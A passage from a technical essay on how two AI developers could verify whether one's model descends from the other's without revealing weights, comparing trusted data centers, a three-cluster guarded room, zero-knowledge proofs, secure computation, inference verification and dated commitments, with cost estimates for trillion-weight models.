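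These doubts matter even more for the larger use that Baker and colleagues suggest, in which AI chips could sign certificates recording which code and data produced a model. B could then show that its training began from random weights, and nobody would have to compare the two models. But the chips would have to make the record during training, so the certificates can't help B with a model it has already finished.

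### A building that both sides guard

Physical attacks require access to the machine, so guards can prevent them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose a *mutually trusted data center*, in which one country could test another's model. Neither the model nor the test questions could leak, and the model's owner couldn't fake the results. The building would have better chips, a limit on outgoing data, and on-site staff with little outside contact. Scher and Thiergart rate its feasibility as medium and estimate 1 to 6 years of development, but think low-tech versions could come sooner if governments wanted them enough.

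A limit on outgoing data suits a descent test particularly well because the verdict is one bit and the models are very large. If the only line out of the building carried 100 bits a second, sending a terabyte would take about 2,500 years.

Baker and colleagues divide the guarding of such a *trusted cluster* between the two sides. The inspecting side supplies, protects and operates the computers, so it can trust the results. The side whose secrets are inside controls everything around the computers. It blocks radio signals, perhaps with a large metal cage, and searches the operators when they leave.

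That division works when only one side has a secret. In a descent test, if A supplied the computers and B controlled the exits, B's weights would be safe, but B could let A's weights out. B would also have to trust a verdict from A's computers. Both sides therefore need to guard the exits, and each needs a computer it trusts.

### A room with three sets of computers

Cankaya's 2026 design gives each side its own computer, on the assumption that rival states won't find a complex chip they can both trust. In one demonstration, researchers sabotaged a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its silicon. The layout was unchanged, so even an electron microscope would have had great difficulty finding the change. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, but according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely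 simple chips.

The design is for checking what a country does with its AI data centers. Devices on the data centers' network publish hashes of the traffic, while the host country keeps the traffic itself. An inspecting country later picks some of the hashes at random. The host feeds the matching data into a sealed room on its own premises, where at least three small clusters of computers repeat the work. The host trusts one cluster, the inspectors trust another, and a third party supplies a third. Nothing leaves the room unless the clusters agree.

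Both sides have to trust only parts that are simple enough to inspect:

- A *splitter* copies the light in one optical fiber into several others. The simplest kind is just strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.
- A *data diode* lets data through in one direction. The sending end has a laser and no sensor, and the receiving end has a sensor and no laser.
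- A *gateway* turns light into an electrical signal and back into light. It sends the message on at a time of its own, which removes anything hidden in the timing or in the light itself.

The gateway contains electronics, and the side that fears a leak supplies the gateway. A splitter gives the sender a copy of the gateway's output, so the sender can check that the gateway didn't change the message.

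#### Adapting it to a descent test

A and B would have to change the design, because each of them is both the party with a secret and the party demanding proof. They could proceed as follows:

1. A, B and a third party each install a cluster, built from different parts and running separately written software. Guards from both sides watch the installation, the cables and each other.
2. A and B publish commitments to their weights and then draw the test's prompts or tokens at random.
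3. Each sends its weights into the room through a data diode. A splitter copies the stream to all three clusters, so none of them can receive a different file.
4. Each cluster checks both files against the commitments.
5. Each cluster computes the score and compares it with the agreed limit.
6. The clusters compare verdicts. If all three match, one bit leaves the room at a time fixed beforehand.
7. The message to A passes through B's gateway, and the message to B passes through A's.
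8. Both sides watch while technicians wipe or destroy the clusters.

A needs to trust only its own cluster to get a correct verdict, because no verdict leaves without that cluster's agreement. Secrecy is harder, since each party's cluster now holds the other's weights. In the original design, a leak to the host country does no harm because the data already belong to it. Here a leak in either direction could be ruinous, so neither A nor B can own the building alone. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter, but expects such a room to need as few as three racks of equipment, which guards can watch very closely.

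The three clusters have to produce identical answers, and ordinary computer arithmetic doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the clusters round every result to two digits. Adding 10 and 0.4 gives 10, and adding another 0.4 still gives 10. But adding 0.4 and 0.4 first gives 0.8, and adding that to 10 gives 11. Different chips add numbers in different orders, so two honest clusters could disagree about a score close to the limit. A and B can fix the order of operations or use whole numbers, as they would in a zero-knowledge proof.

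Secure computers are usually slow, so Cankaya lets a small trusted computer give the heavy work to a fast, untrusted one and check the results. The fast computer never receives the answer the other side has claimed, so it can't repeat it. In a descent test, the small computer could check matrix products with Freivalds' method.

#### Deliberate failures

B could rig its cluster to fail only if A's weights meet a certain condition. The missing verdict would then leak one bit of information about the weights to B, much as a faulty garbled circuit can. At one bit per failed run, B could never copy a whole model, but it might learn a specific fact, such as whether A's model has a certain design feature. Cankaya recommends an agreed limit on failed runs, beyond which there would be an investigation.

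B could also make its cluster disagree to avoid losing. If A's cluster and the third party's both report descent, B looks guilty, but B can blame a fault or accuse the other two of colluding. A and B could prevent this by agreeing to accept a two-to-one majority, but the third party would then decide the result whenever their clusters disagreed. Cankaya wants the parties to settle in advance how investigators would distinguish cheating from malfunction, because treating every fault as cheating would soon destroy an agreement.

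#### Wiping the computers

An inspector can check that a computer has kept nothing by filling its entire memory with random data and asking for pieces from random positions. If a computer with one terabyte of memory can return any piece of a terabyte of random data, it has no room left for weights. The computer has to be disconnected, or it could store the random data elsewhere. Cankaya estimates that the process takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a large group of AI chips and hours for their solid-state drives. These drives have spare capacity that a wipe may not reach, so A and B would do better to use computers without them or shred them afterwards.

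Nobody has built the complete system. Cankaya lists basic problems as unsolved, including how to install each side's computers securely and how to power them, since a power line can carry signals out of the room. A descent test may be an easier first application than monitoring a data center for years. The test happens once, and a version based on HuRef needs so little computing that batteries could power it.

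The routes differ in whom A and B have to trust:

| Route | For a correct verdict | For keeping the weights secret | Who can block the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral expert | The expert | The expert, and the court that would punish a leak | The expert |
| Enclave | The chipmaker, and anyone who can reach the machine | The chipmaker, and anyone who can reach the machine | The machine's owner |
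| Mutually trusted data center | The makers of the shared chips, and the staff | The staff and guards, and the limit on outgoing data | The staff |
| Room with three clusters | One's own cluster | One's own guards and gateway, and the optical parts both sides inspect | Any of the three clusters |

### The warhead comparison

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they need to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it works. Earlier systems measured the object electronically and showed only a green or red light. The host had to be sure that the device wouldn't leak secrets, and the inspectors had to be sure that the light reflected a real measurement. A and B would each need both assurances.

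*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, explains its alternative with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove that they hold equal numbers of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob counts nine of the pairs and finds that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts again. If both buckets now hold 1,030 marbles, the bags were equal, but Bob can't tell whether each bag held 30 marbles or 80.

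The 2014 version, *A Zero Knowledge Protocol For Nuclear Warhead Verification*, fills the detectors differently. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead to a row of detectors, which record neutrons as small bubbles. Fewer neutrons get through the denser parts. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads each detector with as many bubbles as the warhead will prevent from forming there. Suppose a detector would show 1,200 bubbles with nothing in the way. If only 500 will form behind a dense part, the host preloads 700, and if 900 will form behind a lighter part, the host preloads 300. After the exposure, every detector shows about 1,200.

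The inspectors can look at this result freely because they knew beforehand what it would be. A fake that let 800 through the dense part would give 1,500, which is too far from the expected result to be explained by random variation of about 35.

The host could try to prepare a matching preload for a fake, so the inspectors decide at the last moment which set of preloaded detectors goes with which object. With one reference warhead and one fake, the fake has a 50% chance of getting the preload made for it. The chance of this happening in all five of five rounds is 1 in 32, and Glaser (2015) puts the inspectors' confidence at 95%. If the detectors and objects don't match, the bubble counts may also reveal something about the real warhead, which gives the host another reason not to cheat.

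Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method on patterns of aluminum and steel cubes. When the hidden pattern matched the reference, the seven detectors showed only random variation around the expected total. The test clearly detected a left-right swap, an added steel cube and a missing one. Replacing a steel cube with an aluminum one was harder to detect (p = 0.013). The experiment used no nuclear material and only one viewing angle.

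#### Why kinship is harder to test than sameness

The warhead method works because two identical objects have a difference of zero. Identical files are even easier to check, since A and B can just compare hashes. But a descendant differs from its ancestor, and the differences are secret. Suppose three of A's weights are 0.50, −0.20 and 0.10, and in B's fine-tuned copy they are 0.54, −0.23 and 0.10. Subtracting A's from B's gives 0.04, −0.03 and 0. If A saw these differences for the whole model, it could add them to its own weights and get B's model.

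A and B therefore need something to turn the differences into a score before anyone sees them, and that requires the electronics or cryptography that the bubble detectors avoid. They also can't prepare the preloads, because neither has both models. The host of a warhead inspection owns all the objects, so it can measure one and load the detectors to match. B can also reorder a model's hidden units, whereas a warhead's parts stay where they are.

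Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) point out in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* that the warhead test shows only that the objects match the reference, so all of them could be empty containers. Inspectors have to establish by other means that the reference is a real warhead, for example by choosing one from a deployed missile. Tests of whether two models are identical or related have the same limit, because three clusters could all agree on a result for the wrong pair of models.

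Marleau and colleagues considered the inspectors' last-minute choice one of the best parts of the method, and A and B could apply it to their computers. Philippe and colleagues let the inspector pick which detectors to use and take others home for testing. A could bring ten identical computers, and B could choose one for the room and take the other nine apart. A single tampered computer would have a 1 in 10 chance of ending up in the room, and if A had tampered with all ten, B would have nine chances to find out. Some sabotage may be too subtle for B to see, so the guards would still have to watch the computer that goes in.

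## Cost for the largest models

Suppose A's and B's models each have a trillion weights, about as many as Kimi K2. At two bytes per weight, each model takes up two terabytes. The cost of a descent test at this size depends on whether it requires proving that a model ran correctly on some text, how a developer trained it, or that a comparison of stored weights was done correctly.

The discouraging figures in this field are for the first two jobs. For example, Baker and colleagues report an estimate that proving a training run has an overhead of about 500,000 times. But a similarity score such as HuRef's involves only the third job, because the test just multiplies together some of the weights already stored in a file.

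### Proving a run

Some descent tests also require proof of what a model computed. TrFP records a model's internal states on 200 prompts, so B would have to prove what its model computed on each one. Until recently, this requirement ruled out large models. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang wrote in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that existing proof systems could handle models of only up to about 13 billion weights.

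By November this was out of date. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which proves runs of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. In the same month, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, described a system that handles models of about 30 billion weights but doesn't keep the weights secret. All the times in this table are measurements:

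| System | Weights in the model | Hardware | Time to prove a run | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | 81 million | CPU | About an hour | Yes |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 size | CPU | About 22 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | GPU | Under 15 minutes | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion (Qwen2.5-32B) | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| Sable | 30.5 billion (Qwen3-30B-A3B) | One RTX PRO 6000 | 84.7 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
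| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | One H100 | 111 tokens per second, in large batches | Yes |

A proof with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6 cents for 4,096 tokens. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports 71 to 93 times for FlashProve. Both are far below the factor of 1,000 or more that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes as typical.

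Developers measured most of these times on their own systems, but others have roughly reproduced at least one such figure. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reran another group's prover on a model with 270 million weights and got 57.1 tokens per minute, 89% of the published speed.

These measurements give a rough estimate for TrFP. FlashProve handles 24 windows of 1,024 tokens at a time, which takes about 221 seconds at the measured speed. If TrFP's 200 prompts are short enough to fit into one such batch, and the time grows in proportion to the number of stored weights, a trillion-weight model would take about nine minutes. FlashProve's prover uses about 260 gigabytes of ordinary memory for Maverick, so the same scaling gives about 650 gigabytes, which a large server can hold. Somebody would still have to adapt the proof to output TrFP's measurements instead of the next token.

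Shortening the prompt reduces proving time more than lowering the precision of the weights does. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), lengthening the prompt from 4 tokens to 32 raised proving time by a factor of about 1.8, while changing the weights' precision had a much smaller effect.

Some systems are much faster because they check only a sample of the computation. Anchuri and colleagues' protocol takes milliseconds, and *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) adds 0.97% to the time of a run with Llama 2. Neither fits A and B's dispute, because the first shows the verifier some of the model's actual numbers and the setup in the second publishes the model. Song's sampling system hides the weights, but at its default settings it accepts a provider that skips just under half of the computation. This may be acceptable for a customer checking whether a company secretly switched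 to a cheaper model, but B could cheat by falsifying just the numbers that go into the score.

### Committing to a trillion weights

Publishing an ordinary hash takes little time. A processor core with built-in SHA-256 instructions can hash about 2 gigabytes per second, or two terabytes in about 17 minutes. Most of the computation comes later, when B has to prove something about the hashed file, because the proof must repeat the hashing.

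Solberg measured the time needed to prove a BLAKE3 hash, which is computed 64 bytes per step. Each step took 2.8 microseconds to prove. A two-terabyte file contains about 31 billion 64-byte blocks, so proving its hash would take about 24 hours on one GPU.

B can avoid most of this by hashing each table of weights separately, as it would for a neutral expert, and proving only the hashes of the tables that HuRef uses. If the model has 60 layers of equal size, the last two contain about 33 billion weights, or 67 gigabytes, and proving those hashes would take about 49 minutes. For a test that samples 200 million weights in small blocks, as modelDNA does, proving the hashes would take about 18 seconds, but comparing samples directly fails if B has reordered the model. These times are estimates from one measured rate. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so a private version might take longer.

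The other possibility is a commitment designed for proofs, called a *polynomial commitment*. It takes more work to create than a hash, but B can prove statements about the weights without repeating the hashing inside the proof. Measured rates vary widely:

| Source | Measured | Estimate for a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| *zkLLMPoT* (2026) | 124–142 seconds per billion weights | 34–39 hours |
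| *VeriLoRA* (2025) | 156 seconds for 3 billion weights, 554 seconds for 13 billion | 12–14 hours |
| Solberg | 84.7 seconds for 30.5 billion weights, including the proof of a run | At most 46 minutes |

The estimates scale each rate up to a trillion parameters, assuming the same hardware. All three commitments need to be computed only once, and B could split the work among many GPUs.

The *zkLLMPoT* measurements suggest that committing to a large model's weights takes much longer than proving a run. At the measured rate, committing to 13 billion weights would take about half an hour, while proving a run on 512 tokens took 131 seconds. When model size increased about 100-fold, the time to prove a run increased only about 8-fold, but the commitment time grew almost in proportion to the number of weights.

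Solberg's newer system is faster partly because it builds its commitment from hashes. It also avoids the recent doubts about elliptic curves, which apply to *VeriLoRA* because its Hyrax commitments depend on the discrete logarithm problem. Baser and colleagues found a similar gap in speed on a smaller scale, where a tree of hashes with about 17 million entries was about 100 times faster to build than one that used algebraic commitments throughout.

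The improvement since 2025 is even larger than the table suggests. Wang's system for DeepSeek-V3, running on a CPU, took 204,138 seconds (about 57 hours) to prove one multiplication by a matrix of 3.7 million weights. About 95% of that time went into proofs for the matrix itself, including its hash. Later multiplications can reuse these proofs, but at that rate, producing them for a trillion weights would take around 1,700 years.

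Faster proofs may need more storage. Song's design stores about 32 bytes for each committed weight, or about 32 terabytes for a trillion weights. In return, the work for each proof grows only with the number of weights the proof uses.

### Proving that the fingerprint came from the weights

Once B has committed to its weights, it computes HuRef's six tables outside the proof. For two layers with 33 billion weights in total and 4,096 tokens, this takes roughly 140 trillion multiplications, 70 times as many as for LLaMA-7B, but a current AI chip can do them in seconds.

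Freivalds' check reduces the multiplications the proof has to cover from 4,096 per weight to about one, or around 33 billion in total. For comparison, Sable proved 4,096 tokens through all 32 billion weights of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds, including the attention calculations and other steps that HuRef doesn't need. A fingerprint proof should therefore take minutes on one GPU if B used a polynomial commitment, and about an hour if B hashed its tables in the ordinary way.

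Making the proof zero-knowledge probably won't change the cost estimate much. Solberg calculates that FlashProve takes about as long per token, for each weight the token uses, as Sable's proofs of ordinary models, even though FlashProve hides the weights. The larger uncertainty is that nobody has built the proof. All its components exist, but the estimate assumes they work together as efficiently as they do in systems built for another purpose.

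### Traffic between the two parties

In the hybrid protocol, A and B still have to compute the inner product of their fingerprints jointly. Each party knows its own list in full, so instead of using a separate triple for every entry, each can add a random mask to its list and send the masked list once. At 8 bytes per number, the traffic would be:

| List | Numbers | Sent each way | Time at 10 gigabits per second |
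|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 1 trillion | 8 terabytes | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| HuRef's six tables | 101 million | 0.8 gigabytes | Under 1 second |
| A short fingerprint | 100,000 | 0.8 megabytes | Under 1 millisecond |

These figures are calculations that assume a dealer provides matching masks. Without a dealer, homomorphic encryption can do the same job, but an encrypted number often takes up around 50 bytes, which would raise HuRef's traffic to about 5 gigabytes. Defenses against a party that cheats would add more.

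A and B could even send all the weights in masked form in an afternoon, then compute plain cosine similarity. They would not need a fingerprint proof, since the whole model would be the fingerprint. But B could defeat that test by reordering its hidden units, so sending more data would give a weaker result.

A poorly chosen method of linking the fingerprints to their commitments could require more data transfer than the rest of the test. If A and B used a garbled circuit to hash HuRef's tables and compare the result with the published value, the circuit for one set of tables would be about 9 terabytes. SHA-256 needs about 22,000 AND gates for each 64 bytes of input, and each gate takes 32 bytes to send in a standard design.

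It is better to check one random combination of the entries, much as Freivalds' check does. Each party proves the value of that combination for its committed fingerprint, with a random number added to hide it. The joint protocol computes the same combination from the data it received. If the two values agree, the committed fingerprint and the received data almost certainly match.

Running a whole language model jointly is much slower. In 2023, a system called PUMA, which splits the data among three computers, took about five minutes to generate one token with LLaMA-7B. Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026) designed an efficient protocol for running an open model on two servers that don't collude. The protocol keeps the user's question secret while the weights are public, which is the opposite of what A and B need. For tests such as TrFP, each side should therefore run its own model and prove its result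 separately.

### Experts, different designs and rounding

Many of the largest models are *mixtures of experts*. Their feed-forward layers consist of many small networks, and each token passes through only a few of them. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token. This reduces the computation needed to run the model, but a comparison has to read stored weights whether or not a particular token uses them.

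Using fewer weights per token also reduces the time to prove a run less than proportionally. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about a tenth of its weights per token, yet its proof took 84.7 seconds, compared with 121.8 seconds for the similar-sized Qwen3-32B, which uses all of them. In a long text, nearly every expert processes some tokens, so the prover still has to handle most of the weights.

B could shuffle the experts as well as the hidden units inside them. Adding up the contributions of all the experts in a layer, as if they were one wide network, would make HuRef's feed-forward term independent of their order. The tables would stay the same size, so the joint computation would be no larger. But the sum leaves out the router that chooses the experts, so someone would have to test whether it still separates related models from unrelated ones.

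Differences in model design are more of a problem for the test's accuracy than for the resources it needs. HuRef's tables are always 4,096 by 4,096, but A and B must choose tokens that exist in both vocabularies. When two models' shapes differ too much to compare weights directly, Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA replaces the missing signal with the average for unrelated models. This is a sensible guard against false accusations, but B could weaken the evidence by changing the shape of its layers.

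Zhu and colleagues' extension for unusual designs trains standard blocks to imitate the original ones. B could train each block outside the proof and prove only that its outputs are close enough to the original's on agreed inputs. But B could also try many equally good imitations and submit the one least like A's model, so both sides should fix the training recipe and its random numbers beforehand.

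Rounding matters less when proving something about stored weights than when proving that a model was run correctly. Most proof systems replace the chip's rounded arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, so their proofs cover a slightly different model. In one test, Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. Song's system avoids this mismatch by accepting the chip's own results within a small margin of error.

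A comparison of weights needs no such margin, because the file contains exact numbers and both sides can convert them by the same rule. The small conversion errors hardly affect the score. Even the heavily rounded copy of Mistral-7B in modelDNA's tests matched its original almost perfectly. For TrFP and similar tests, someone would have to check that the limit still works when the proof uses an integer version of the model.

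The choice of integer format can still increase storage or create a loophole. When Wang converted DeepSeek-V3 to integers, the model grew from 680 gigabytes to 2.5 terabytes. Smaller integers take less space, but Sable's arithmetic wraps around to zero at about 2.1 billion. The inner product of two lists of 101 million 8-bit entries can reach 1.6 trillion, so B could pass off a false total that differs from the true one by a multiple of that limit. To prevent this, the proof has to add up short blocks and combine their sums without wrapping around. The joint computation uses 8-byte numbers, which can hold the sum of even a trillion products of 8-bit entries.

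### The slowest step on each route

The computation in an enclave or a guarded room is ordinary arithmetic, so with an AI chip, most of the time goes into moving files. Loading both models, 4 terabytes in all, takes about 53 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. One processor core could check both hashes in another 33 minutes. HuRef's calculation would then take over an hour per model on an ordinary processor, or seconds on an AI chip.

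Running AI chips in protected mode slows them only slightly. In 2024 the company Phala Network measured a slowdown of under 7% for typical language-model queries on Nvidia's H100. Even with a tenfold slowdown, HuRef's calculation would take a few minutes on an AI chip.

For HuRef's test on two trillion-weight models, the slowest steps would be:

| Route | Slowest step | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
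| Zero-knowledge proof, one model secret | Committing to the weights in a form suited to proofs, or proving an ordinary hash | Under an hour with the fastest measured method; about 24 hours if B published only one hash of the whole file |
| Secure two-party computation | The same commitment and fingerprint proof, which each side prepares alone | The same for each side; seconds for the joint inner product |
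| Enclave | Loading and checking the files | About an hour and a half |
| Guarded room | Installing, inspecting and guarding the computers | Depends on people; about an hour and a half to load and check the files |

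## Whether the submitted weights are the ones in dispute

Suppose B copied A's model and sells access to the copy. For the test, B commits to a different model that it trained from scratch and never sold. B's proofs are valid, the joint computation is correct, and the verdict is "not related". The verdict is correct for the two submitted files, but it doesn't apply to the model A complained about, so premise 3 fails.

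Cryptography alone can't show that B submitted the weights in dispute. A commitment binds B to one file, but B has many files of the right size and format, and no one can tell from the numbers in them which is the model that answers customers.

B benefits from submitting a decoy only if the test reports "not related". If the file B submits descends from A's model, A has caught B, whatever else B runs. If A suspects that B built on a public model, A could get a "related" verdict by retraining that public model a little and submitting it as its own secret one. A "not related" verdict therefore needs evidence that B's file is the model in dispute, and a "related" verdict needs the same evidence for A's file.

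### Checking the answers of a live service

If B sells access to its model, A can become a customer, save the answers and demand proof that the committed weights produced them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of check *inference verification*.

The check works because a language model's answers are reproducible once the random numbers are known. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and a random number picks one. Suppose the committed model gives "yes" 0.6, "no" 0.3 and "maybe" 0.1, and the random number is 0.72. The running totals are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0. The first total above 0.72 is 0.9, so the model picks "no". A different model might give "yes" 0.75, "no" 0.2 and "maybe" 0.05, and the same random number would then pick "yes". If A sends the seed that generates the random numbers along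 with its question, B can't choose numbers that suit the decoy.

Differences between two models' outputs add up over a long answer. Rinberg and colleagues describe a check called Token-DiFR, which can distinguish a model from a copy of itself rounded to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A separately trained decoy should differ from the model far more than the rounded copy does.

Some checks that need less computation feed the finished answer through the model and compare its internal states with those the provider recorded. They show only that the text is consistent with the model. Any language model can process any text, so B could generate an answer with the stolen model, then run the decoy on it and record the decoy's internal states.

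A can't rerun B's model, so B has to supply a zero-knowledge proof. Anthropic's FlashProve has produced such proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. Even with the same weights and seed, chips that round differently can give different answers. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by comparing the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. B commits to these scores as it serves each answer. If A challenges an answer, B proves how far its scores are from those the committed model would give for the same tokens in exact arithmetic. Rounding produces small distances with a predictable spread, while a different model produces much larger ones.

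B needs to prove only a random sample of its answers. Suppose it uses another model for 10% of questions, and the check recognizes just 1% of those false answers. Each challenge then exposes B with a probability of 0.001. For a 95% chance of catching B, the number of challenges has to be

$$N=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.1\times 0.01)}\approx 3{,}000$$

Guo and colleagues measured a slowdown of only about 1%, because a large service answers so many questions. But they designed the system to catch providers who cheat to save money. They exclude a provider that accepts higher computing costs to serve a different model, and they assume the provider can't tell the auditor's questions from anyone else's. A company accused of theft might be willing to pay to run two models. If B recognized A's account or A's style of question, it could send those questions to the decoy and everyone else's to the copy.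 *Ventor-QTest* (2026) lists intermittent substitution and adaptive routing among the ways a hosted service can depart from the model it advertises. A would do better to collect answers from B's ordinary customers than to ask its own questions.

An honest B could also fail. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes an audit in which a third of the tested services offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the published weights. Providers often round a model's weights to serve it more cheaply, so B should commit to every version it serves, including rounded ones.

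B might also switch its service to the decoy on the day A complains. To catch this, A needs answers from before the complaint, and B needs to have kept a record of how it produced them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme in which the provider stores hashes of intermediate values for every request. The customer can later pick a group of layers and recompute it inside an enclave, and a substituted model produces a mismatch. If B had to sign those hashes when it sent each answer, A could challenge an answer from six months earlier.

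Gong, Liu and Li (2026) found in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a valid inference proof doesn't show that the provider ran a model as large as it declared, because the proof ties the answers only to the weights the provider chose to commit to.

### Models that outsiders can't query

These checks all require answers from the disputed model. If B uses the copy only internally, for example to write code or to help develop its next model, A has no answers to check. B could sell access to the model that isn't a copy, pass every audit and keep the copy for its own staff.

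Scher and Thiergart consider secret models used internally harder to monitor than released ones, and say outsiders may struggle to detect their use in AI development and cyber operations. They suggest finding such models through whistleblowers, interviews, leaks and spies. These sources could give A grounds for suspicion, but a witness who says that B has a secret model usually can't identify which of B's files it is.

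Inspectors with access to B's data centers could have enclaves hash the weights during training, testing and use, then compare the hashes. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready within 1 to 4 years. A match would prove that the same model ran on all the machines that B declared, but B could run the copy on an undeclared machine.

### What a dated commitment adds

If B commits to its model on the day of release, it can't wait to see which test A proposes and then prepare a file that passes. The commitment hides the weights, so B loses nothing by publishing it early. A thief could still commit to a decoy on the first day, but any answer its service gave from then on might not match the decoy.

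Commitment dates also help establish which model came first, which a symmetric similarity score can't show. A commitment from March proves that the file existed in March, but not that the file was new then or that the person who published the commitment made the file. If B steals A's finished model on Monday and commits to it on Tuesday, and A commits on Friday, B has the earlier date.

A can protect itself by committing to the versions of the model it saves during training. When training ends, A has a series of dated commitments going back to the first weeks. A thief who took only the finished file has no such series, and any it invented would be dated after the theft.

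Someone has to record when each hash was published. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) gives this job to a notary, which could be a registry or a blockchain. A registry for descent disputes would also need to require each entry to name a product and version, and accept only one file for each. Otherwise, because publishing a hash takes almost no effort, B could register a hundred files and later submit whichever one suited it.

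Developers update their models, so the version in use soon differs from the one they registered. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) offers a way to connect the two. B commits to both versions and proves in zero knowledge that the difference between them stays within an agreed limit. The limit might apply to the total size of the change, the number of weights changed, or the number of independent directions in the change. B could use a chain of such proofs to link today's service to a commitment from two years ago.

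A can't use this method against B, because whoever writes the proof needs both sets of weights. B also can't use it to show independence. The method can prove that two models are close, but a failure to produce such a proof for A's model would not be evidence that they are far apart.

A date also doesn't show whether the file was altered earlier. B can alter copied weights before committing to them, and the commitment then fixes the altered file just as it would an original. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, show how much freedom a developer has before it commits. They engineered the training data to produce a model with a valid certificate of over 99% accuracy on the auditor's data but less than 30% accuracy on fresh data of the same kind. This is another reason to draw the test's prompts or tokens only after both sides have committed.

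### Proving one's own history

B could also answer the accusation by proving that it trained its model from random weights, which requires no comparison with A's model. The proof involves only B's secrets, so B can write it alone. It also avoids the weaknesses of fingerprints, since disguising the final weights doesn't change how training began.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed a system for such proofs in June 2026. They wanted to help governments check claims about large training runs, such as how much computing power a run used, but most of the design also suits a dispute over descent.

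The design relies on *Merkle trees*, which let B commit to a huge file and later open a small piece of it. Suppose a file has eight pieces. B hashes each piece, hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then one, which is the *root*. To show that piece 3 belongs to the file, B reveals that piece and three hashes: the hash of piece 4, the joint hash of pieces 1 and 2, and the joint hash of pieces 5 to 8. Anyone can then recompute the root. With a billion pieces, 30 hashes are enough. In a zero-knowledge proof, even the opened piece stays hidden.

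The system works as follows:

1. **Commitments before training.** B writes a precise description of one training step, including the model's architecture. It publishes a single hash of this specification S, the dataset D and the initial weights $W_0$:

   $$h = H\big(H(S)\,\|\,R(D)\,\|\,R(W_0)\big)$$

Here H is a hash function, R is a Merkle root, and the double bar joins values end to end.
2. **Genesis proof.** An auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. B runs one full training step on them, starting from $W_0$, and proves in zero knowledge that it used those examples and followed the specification.
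3. **Step commitments.** At every later step, B publishes Merkle roots of the new weights and of selected intermediate results. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so B can't change an old entry without changing all the later ones.
4. **Network taps.** Devices that the auditor controls hash the traffic between B's machines. Without them, B could invent consistent commitments for a training run that never took place.
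5. **Sampled challenges.** The auditor commits to a secret random seed before training and reveals it only after B publishes the last entry. The seed determines which steps, layers and numbers B must prove. B reruns those parts and proves that the results match both its commitments and the hashes from the taps.

The auditor samples individual entries at random. B can't use Freivalds' check on its matrix products because the proof covers the chips' own rounded arithmetic, in which the order of addition affects the result, so the check would reject correct products. If at least 1% of a table's entries are wrong, the probability that 4,605 random samples miss all of them is at most about $10^{-20}$.

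#### The estimated cost

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the developer's overhead at 2–10%, far below the 500,000-fold overhead that Baker and colleagues reported. The higher figure assumes a proof of the whole computation. The lower one assumes that B trains normally, keeps a record and proves only what the auditor samples.

For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, on a budget of $100 million, the costs would be:

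| Item | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chips' arithmetic exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight chips |
| Hashing results at every step | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate |
| Storing recent versions of the weights | Under 0.1% | Estimate |
| Answering the auditor's challenges | About 0.33% | Estimate |

The largest item is needed because B has to reproduce the exact numbers it hashed months earlier. Proving one full step would take about 7 hours on 1,024 AI chips and cost about $14,000, so the auditor could request only a few such proofs and would rely mostly on smaller challenges.

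Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029. That depends on a component that doesn't exist yet, a zero-knowledge proof of *backpropagation* (the calculation that determines how each weight should change) for a full language model in the chips' own arithmetic. They call this the riskiest part of the plan and say that a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol.

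A simpler system already works on small models. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the developer keeps a signed record of every training step, and Liu and Sharma's software replays about 1% of the steps to check them. On a model with 2 billion weights, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. But the software that signs the record runs on the developer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge that software's behavior, and A would have little reason to assume this about B.

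#### One false step

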